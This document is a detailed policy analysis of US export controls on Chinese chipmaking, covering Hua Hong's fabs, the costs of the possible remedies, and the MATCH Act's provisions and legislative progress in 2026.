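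Trade data offers a better test of the related complaint about backfill. In a European Commission study, *The unintended effects of U.S. export controls on the semiconductor supply chain*, Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026) used monthly trade figures and found that exports of chipmaking tools from the EU, Japan and Singapore rose significantly after unilateral US measures. This supports the complaint, although exports from Singapore may include machines made there by American companies. The study provides little evidence about Chinese toolmakers, because their domestic sales do not appear in export figures.

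China would have tried to replace foreign tools even without export controls. It made this official policy in 2015, and Huali was testing Kingsemi's machines in 2018, four years before the first broad US rule. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* gives the example of Tesla, which helped build a Chinese electric-car supply chain that now also serves its competitors. Continued access to American tools might likewise have helped Chinese rivals develop.

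The controls probably did speed up Chinese production of etching and deposition machines, since the domestic share of tool purchases rose from 10% to 35% just after American suppliers became unreliable. Subsidies and purchasing rules also contributed, and no study has separated their effects. China can buy more of its own tools while its best chips remain years behind, so the controls could have both sped up its toolmaking and delayed its chipmaking. *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (Wessner, 2026) similarly concludes that controls can delay China but can't secure lasting American leadership. A late cut-off causes less delay because the fab already has many of its tools, but it still gives the owner a reason to buy Chinese tools.

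### Which lines are most vulnerable

A cut-off hurts an unfinished fab most. If Fab 8a had few tools in April 2026, a cut-off that all supplier countries joined could keep it from making advanced chips at all. If only the American companies stopped supplying it, it could buy many machines from Tokyo Electron and Chinese suppliers but would struggle to replace KLA's inspection tools.

Among lines already running, SMIC's most advanced ones would be hurt most by a ban on servicing ASML's machines. They make chips more advanced than 7 nm by repeated exposure, which leaves the least room for a scanner to drift out of alignment. Huali's 7 nm line at Fab 6 is small but probably less fragile, because Huali can take parts and whole machines from the 28 nm production around it. The line could then keep making a few thousand wafers a month, but this would reduce 28 nm production, and the line would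 be hard to expand.

Large fabs for 28 nm chips or NAND are the least vulnerable to a cut-off. They have many identical machines, and Chinese tools can increasingly handle their processes.

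## Which rule changes would close the gap, and what would they cost?

The surest way to stop a new 7 nm fab is to ban sales of immersion scanners to anyone in China, because officials then don't have to find the fab first. This is also the most expensive of the four main remedies, since most of those scanners probably go to fabs that make ordinary chips and memory. The other three cost less, but each leaves part of the delay. In December 2026 Congress was close to passing the MATCH Act, which combines a countrywide scanner ban with US jurisdiction over foreign tools. Its April 2026 text gave allied governments 240 days to adopt matching controls, which is long enough to equip a small production line.

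### Which part of the delay each remedy removes

The table shows how each remedy would affect the four delays that make up fab lag.

| Remedy | Noticing the fab | Deciding to act | Legal effect | Allied action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster list updates | No change | Faster | Faster | Faster for tools, no change for fabs |
| Listing whole companies | Unnecessary if the owner is listed | Unnecessary if the owner is listed | Immediate | No change |
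| Countrywide tool controls | Unnecessary | Unnecessary | Immediate | Unnecessary once every supplier country has the control |
| US jurisdiction over foreign tools | No change | No change | No change | Unnecessary if foreign companies obey |

BIS could update its lists and act on suspected fabs sooner without any new law. About five months passed between McGuire's testimony on Huali's 7 nm process and the April letters, so once the project was public, a faster decision could have saved at most those five months. The cost would depend on how often BIS mistakenly cut off a fab that made only older chips. Each time, American toolmakers would lose their share of the fab's spending on tools, which is about $1 billion a year for a fab expanding as fast as Fab 6 planned to.

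Allied governments could also update their lists of controlled tools faster, as the Dutch did after the US rule of December 2024. But this would not stop Tokyo Electron from selling an ordinary etching machine to Fab 6.

**Listing whole companies.** If BIS listed every company in the Hua Hong group, American sales to the group's existing fabs would stop at once. BIS would have to revive the affiliates rule to cover fabs that the group later built under new subsidiaries. The main drawback is that the listing would also restrict ordinary trade, including sales to Hua Hong's three Wuxi lines for older kinds of chips. Those lines have a combined planned capacity of 178,000 wafers a month, nearly 60 times the capacity of about 3,000 with which the 7 nm line is due to start.

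China has also shown, in the trade deal that suspended the affiliates rule, that it will bargain hard over this remedy.

**Countrywide tool controls** would block sales to ordinary fabs as well as advanced ones. Chinese companies bought an estimated 89 of ASML's NXT:1980i scanners in 2025, at roughly €65 million each. A 7 nm line for 3,000 wafers a month needs about three. If ASML didn't know which order was for such a line, it would have had to give up all 89 sales to withhold those three. The other 86 were worth about €5.6 billion. That figure overstates the unnecessary losses, because some of those 86 may have gone to SMIC's advanced lines or to CXMT, which plans to make more memory for AI chips. But much of the lost trade would still be in scanners for ordinary chips.

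A ban would also do nothing about the NXT:1980i scanners already in China, of which Huali would need only about 1%.

The Dutch government could do most of this by itself. Its officials would only have to refuse licence applications that they now mostly approve.

**US jurisdiction over foreign tools.** BIS could claim authority over any machine that contains American parts or chips made with American tools, and end the exemption for the Netherlands and Japan. An order about Fab 6 would then bind ASML and Tokyo Electron on the same day as Lam Research. This would disrupt ordinary trade fairly little because officials would still target particular fabs.

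The larger drawback is that foreign toolmakers would have a reason to remove American technology from their machines. They could avoid a de minimis rule by buying the controlled parts elsewhere, but a rule based on chips would be much harder to avoid because they would struggle to find chips made without American tools. ASML could spend several years replacing some American components, and its scanners would still fall under US jurisdiction. But Washington would lose some practical influence with each component replaced, because it is easier to stop an American supplier from shipping a part than to penalise a Dutch company for selling a finished machine.

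### Comparing the remedies on one line

Modeling a fab's capacity as the output its scarcest type of tool allows can show how the remedies differ. Suppose a line for 10,000 wafers a month receives its tools evenly over 12 months. Officials notice the line two months after the first delivery and take five more months to decide. The allies follow eight months later, after all the tools have arrived.

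For faster updates, the table assumes that the decision takes one month and the allies follow in four. The last two columns show the line's final capacity in wafers a month, depending on whether allied suppliers replace all the blocked American tools or none.

| Remedy | US stops | Allies stop | All replaced | None replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Month 7 | Month 15 | 10,000 | 5,800 |
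| Faster updates | Month 3 | Month 7 | 5,800 | 2,500 |
| Owner listed in advance | Month 0 | Never | 10,000 | 0 |
| US jurisdiction over foreign tools | Month 7 | Month 7 | 5,800 | 5,800 |
| Owner listed in advance, plus US jurisdiction | Month 0 | Month 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Countrywide scanner ban in every supplier country | Month 0 for scanners | Month 0 for scanners | 0 | 0 |

Combining a company listing with US jurisdiction would shorten the delay much more than either would alone. The listing removes the wait for officials to find the fab, and jurisdiction removes the wait for allies to adopt matching controls. BIS already has a tool that combines the two, the footnote 5 designation on the Entity List, but it exempts the countries whose suppliers matter most.

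The zeros are too optimistic if the owner can take machines from its other fabs, or if the line is converted from 28 nm. The scanner ban gives zero only for a line that can't get a scanner inside China.

### The MATCH Act

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act would set a deadline for allied governments to match American controls. If they missed it, BIS would have to extend US jurisdiction to their companies' tools. BIS can already do much of this, but the bill would take away its discretion (Tom's Hardware, *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*). The bill would also make it harder for a president to suspend the controls in a trade deal, the way the affiliates rule was suspended.

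Michael Baumgartner, a Republican representative from Washington State, introduced the bill in early April 2026. A 27 March draft of the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), would have restricted five Chinese companies. It named Huawei and Hua Hong, and covered SMIC, CXMT and YMTC by referring to section 5949 of a 2022 defence law, which limits federal purchases of their chips.

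On 20 April Baumgartner offered a replacement text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). It no longer named Hua Hong or Huawei, and it gave the allies more time.

| | First version | 20 April substitute |
|---|---|---|
| First review of tools and fabs | Within 60 days | Within 90 days |
| Deadline for allied controls | 150 days | 240 days |
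| Longest waiver | 90 days | 60 days |
| Latest deadline with a waiver | 240 days | 300 days |
| Policy on export licences | Denial | Presumption of denial |
| Hua Hong's fabs | All | Only those producing advanced chips |
| Immersion scanners | All | Apparently all |
| Cryogenic etching machines, used for advanced memory | Named | Not named |

The first version covered any facility that one of the five companies had ever owned, as well as facilities owned by companies that had a joint venture or joint research agreement with one of them. This part did not require the facility to be in China, so read literally, it could have applied to a European fab whose owner had a joint venture with Hua Hong. The substitute dropped that language.

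Both versions call for countrywide controls on certain tools and much tighter controls on certain fabs. The tools, which the substitute calls "key chokepoint" equipment, include everything in several entries on the US control list, plus any other tool that no country of concern makes in high volume with capabilities comparable to the market leader's. The countries of concern are China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and the Secretary of State can add others under a US arms embargo. The text identifies immersion scanners through one of the list entries but omits part of that entry, apparently the limit on alignment error. If so, it covers every model of immersion scanner.

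The substitute would also control servicing. ASML would need a licence to repair or update an immersion scanner at any Chinese-owned fab, even one that made only 28 nm chips. The text sets a presumption of denial for new machines but no standard for servicing licences at ordinary fabs, so BIS could approve repairs there. Existing foreign-owned fabs in China, such as Samsung's, would be exempt, but new ones would not.

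Part of the bill puts Chinese toolmakers' facilities under the same controls as advanced fabs, which would restrict the imported lenses and light sources that China's new scanners need. This partly answers the objection that controls help Chinese toolmakers by giving them customers, because a toolmaker that can't get components benefits less from having more customers.

A further amendment, filed in June for inclusion in the annual defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would change the test for which tools are chokepoints. Officials would compare Chinese tools with those sold by "the United States and allied supplier countries", without reference to the market leader. If a Chinese etching machine matched a second-rank Japanese model but not Lam Research's best, foreign etching machines of that type would be chokepoint tools under the April test, but under the June wording a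 lawyer could argue that China already makes a comparable machine and that imports can continue.

Negotiators from both chambers released the text of the defence bill on 8 December. It may differ from the April substitute, so the deadlines and definitions discussed below could change.

### How the substitute would treat an unfinished fab

Hua Hong's Fab 8a was apparently still under construction in April 2026. It does not qualify as a key facility under any of the substitute's three tests.

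The first covers facilities in China "engaged in the production" of advanced chips, and an empty building isn't producing any. BIS has read similar language in section 744.23 to include future production, and it might read this bill the same way. But the bill's introductory findings refer to companies "engaged in efforts to produce" such chips. Since the drafters used a broader phrase there, a court could conclude that they meant the definition to be narrower.

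The second way covers facilities of companies in two paragraphs of the 2022 law. Those paragraphs name SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, but not Hua Hong. The first version of the bill also suggests that Hua Hong is not in this group, because it listed "Huawei or Hua Hong" separately from the companies in that law. The third way covers Chinese toolmakers, so it does not apply to Hua Hong, which makes chips.

It is unclear whether the text covers even an unfinished SMIC fab. It refers to a facility of a named company "that is restricted" by US controls as of 1 January 2026. The text covers every fab SMIC builds later if "that is restricted" describes the company, but only fabs that already faced restrictions on that date if it describes the facility.

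The Act would therefore reach Fab 8a only through the countrywide controls. After the deadline, Huali would need a licence to buy immersion scanners for it. Inspection machines might need one too, because Chinese fabs still import most of theirs, and so might coating machines, because Tokyo Electron dominates that market. Ordinary etching and deposition machines are less likely to count as chokepoints, because Chinese companies already make many of them. Tokyo Electron could keep selling those to Fab 8a until the fab began making advanced chips, so the Act would still allow much of the backfill that its supporters complain about.

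The lack of these scanners would in theory stop the fab, but Huali could try to move a few from Fab 6 or buy them from another Chinese company. The substitute would require a licence for such transfers, but that requirement would be as hard to enforce as the existing rule.

Once Fab 8a started advanced production, every tool, spare part and service visit would need a licence, but by then it would already have most of the machines it needed. Fab 6 would come under these stricter terms earlier if Huali starts 7 nm production on schedule and officials accept the evidence.

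The simplest fix would be to extend the definition to facilities preparing to produce advanced chips, including those under construction. That would catch more ordinary fabs by mistake, because a fab's plans are easier to misjudge than its products. Restoring Hua Hong's name would avoid the problem of proof but put the Wuxi lines back under the ban.

### Whether 240 days is fast enough

If the president signed the bill on 31 December 2026 and it kept the April deadlines, the schedule would be as follows.

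| Step | Latest date |
|---|---|
| First review of tools and fabs | 31 March 2027 |
| Report to Congress on talks with allies | 30 April 2027 |
| Allied controls in place | 28 August 2027 |
| Allied controls in place, with a waiver | 27 October 2027 |
| Second annual review | 31 March 2028 |
| Second set of US regulations | 28 August 2028 |

For a fab that has just broken ground, 240 days is probably fast enough. Hua Hong's earlier fabs received their first tools 15 to 18 months after construction began, so a countrywide control would take effect at least seven months before the tools arrived. A fab already 10 months into construction when the bill passed would receive its first tools at about the time of the deadline.

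The bill is too slow for a line already receiving tools. If deliveries for the 10,000-wafer line began on the day the bill became law and allied suppliers replaced all the blocked American tools, the line would reach 4,100 wafers a month under the first version's 150-day deadline, 6,600 under the substitute's 240-day deadline and 8,200 with the waiver. A line of 3,000 wafers a month could be complete in all three cases.

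The substitute acknowledges that buyers will use the time to stockpile. To get the extra 60 days, the Commerce Secretary would need the State, Defense and Energy departments to agree. They would have to certify that an extension was in the national interest despite the stockpiling risk, and that an allied government was taking concrete steps to adopt controls. They would also have to tell Congress what they had done to prevent stockpiling in the meantime. But these conditions apply only to the extra 60 days, and the text does not limit purchases during the first 240.

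Chinese buyers have known about the proposal since April 2026, so by the end of August 2027 they would have had nearly 17 months' warning. They showed little sign of rushing to buy in the first half of 2026, when China's share of ASML's sales fell. They may already have bought enough tools, or Dutch licences may have become harder to get.

The 240-day deadline applies to the allies and to new US rules for American tools. If the allies miss it, the Commerce Secretary "shall" extend US jurisdiction to their tools, but the April text sets no date for those regulations. BIS would presumably prepare them in advance. If it didn't, the delay would continue past day 240 without anyone clearly breaking the law.

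The waiver could also subject American companies to the new rules two months before their competitors, because it moves the deadline for allies to day 300 but leaves the one for American tools at day 240. Another clause forbids using the waiver in a way that harms American companies' technology leadership, so officials might have to delay the American rules too.

**Annual reviews.** The substitute requires a review after 90 days and then once a year. If a fab began advanced production on 1 April 2027, the day after the first review is due, officials would not have to identify it until the end of March 2028. The next set of regulations would not be due until 28 August 2028, nearly 17 months after production began. By then, the line in the example would have received all its tools.

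These dates are deadlines, so officials could act sooner, and BIS could still send letters to American companies. BIS could also write the first regulations to cover any facility that meets the definition, so that new fabs would be controlled without waiting for a review. But sellers would have to work out for themselves which fabs make advanced chips, as they do now. If the allies had already satisfied Washington with their own controls, the bill would set no deadline for them to add a newly identified fab.

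Officials could mostly avoid the delay by reviewing fabs every quarter, or by requiring a decision within a fixed time after credible evidence appears. Countrywide tool controls don't have this delay because they stop a new fab from buying the tool even if no review has identified the fab.

### Could the allies meet the deadline?

Under the substitute, the allies could comply without copying American law, as long as their own controls and licensing policies had the same practical effect. The Dutch could comply on immersion scanners by refusing licences under their existing rules.

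The Netherlands and Japan would find it much harder to match the controls on particular fabs, because they would need new legislation or an untested use of existing powers. Even among their earlier controls on types of tool, only the Dutch update of April 2025 would have met a 240-day deadline. Japan's 2023 controls would have needed the waiver.

The bill would probably lead to American jurisdiction over at least some allied tools, unless Washington accepted partial measures as sufficient. The officials who decide whether allied controls have the same practical effect would also be negotiating with those allies, and could judge the controls leniently.

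As a less direct alternative, BIS can restrict what foreign companies do with essential American components. For example, it could forbid the use of light sources from Cymer, ASML's American subsidiary, in scanners for China without claiming authority over the whole scanner. This would be easier to enforce than a claim based on a single chip, but it would give ASML a strong reason to buy more from Cymer's Japanese competitor, Gigaphoton.

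### Supporters and opponents

The sponsors defend the bill on grounds of security and fairness. John Moolenaar, a cosponsor and chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, said it would close loopholes and create "a level playing field for U.S. and allied toolmakers" (Ripon Advance, *Moolenaar, Huizenga offer bill to protect America's chip making leadership*). FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorsed the first version, described it as closing "the allied gap" in controls. Chen and Tozzi (2026), in *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, also want Washington to bring its partners along, citing China's military ambitions.

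The bill would both help and hurt American toolmakers. If Tokyo Electron has to stop supplying a restricted fab, Lam Research doesn't get the order back, and gains only because its competitor can't use the ban to win a long-term customer. The substitute would also extend countrywide controls to American chokepoint tools, including some that ordinary Chinese fabs can buy now. KLA has the most to lose, because it loses few sales to backfill today and its inspection machines are likely to meet the definition of a chokepoint.

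The drafters tried to protect American companies from facing controls alone. One clause provides that nothing in the Act directs officials to adopt controls that the allies don't match in practice. That clause is hard to reconcile with the requirement to tighten the American rules by day 240 whatever the allies do. An administration that wanted to avoid a dispute could cite it as a reason to do less.

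ASML announced its opposition to the bill on 9 December. The company fears knock-on effects for the whole chip industry, according to Boero's *Le géant européen ASML s'oppose au MATCH Act et s'inquiète des restrictions* (2026). The bill could put up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

The $9 billion figure looks like an upper limit. The estimates of China's NXT:1980i purchases imply sales of about €5.8 billion a year in 2024 and 2025, so the rest would have to come from much of ASML's servicing in China, some other machines or both. ASML could probably also sell some of the scanners to other customers. Lost servicing would be harder to replace because the machines that need it are in China.

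IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reports that the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, and the trade minister, Sjoerdsma, promised to do everything they could to get the proposal dropped, and that Sjoerdsma planned talks in Washington on 9 and 10 December. The European Commission shares the Dutch objection to Washington deciding for its allies. In early December Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, said allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation and nobody should impose them unilaterally.

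This objection is stronger against the bill's jurisdiction part than against a scanner ban that the Netherlands adopts itself. But in the four years since the first US rule, consultation alone has not produced an allied control on sales to particular fabs. European governments have not yet offered a faster procedure that would make the bill unnecessary.

China would probably retaliate more strongly against the MATCH Act than it did against the April letters. In July, when Congress moved to add the bill and two other chip measures to the defence bill, Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The Netherlands and Japan would be easy targets because they would be applying the controls. As in the Nexperia dispute, retaliation could hurt industries unrelated to chipmaking tools. None of the estimates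 of ASML's losses includes that damage.

### The bill in December 2026

By 9 December the MATCH Act was in the negotiated defence bill but was not yet law. The House had passed its version on 22 July, and the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December. That text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), also covers unrelated subjects such as forests and water projects.

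Support for the chip measures had little to do with Hua Hong. Lawmakers had questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about AI chips reaching China. *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that lawmakers then backed the package because both parties criticised Huang and Nvidia's compliance with export controls. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the three measures to the defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) described Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed.

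A few days later, Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, called the MATCH Act too broad and said it might slip into 2027 if Congress could not amend it in time. IO+ reported his remarks on the morning of 8 December, and the negotiated text came out that evening. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reported that the text included the MATCH Act, and relayed a *South China Morning Post* report that the bill presses allies to stop servicing tools at Chinese fabs.

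The House Rules Committee was due to consider the text on 9 December, before final votes in both chambers. The House could vote that same week (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the MATCH Act was much more likely to pass as part of one than as a separate bill.
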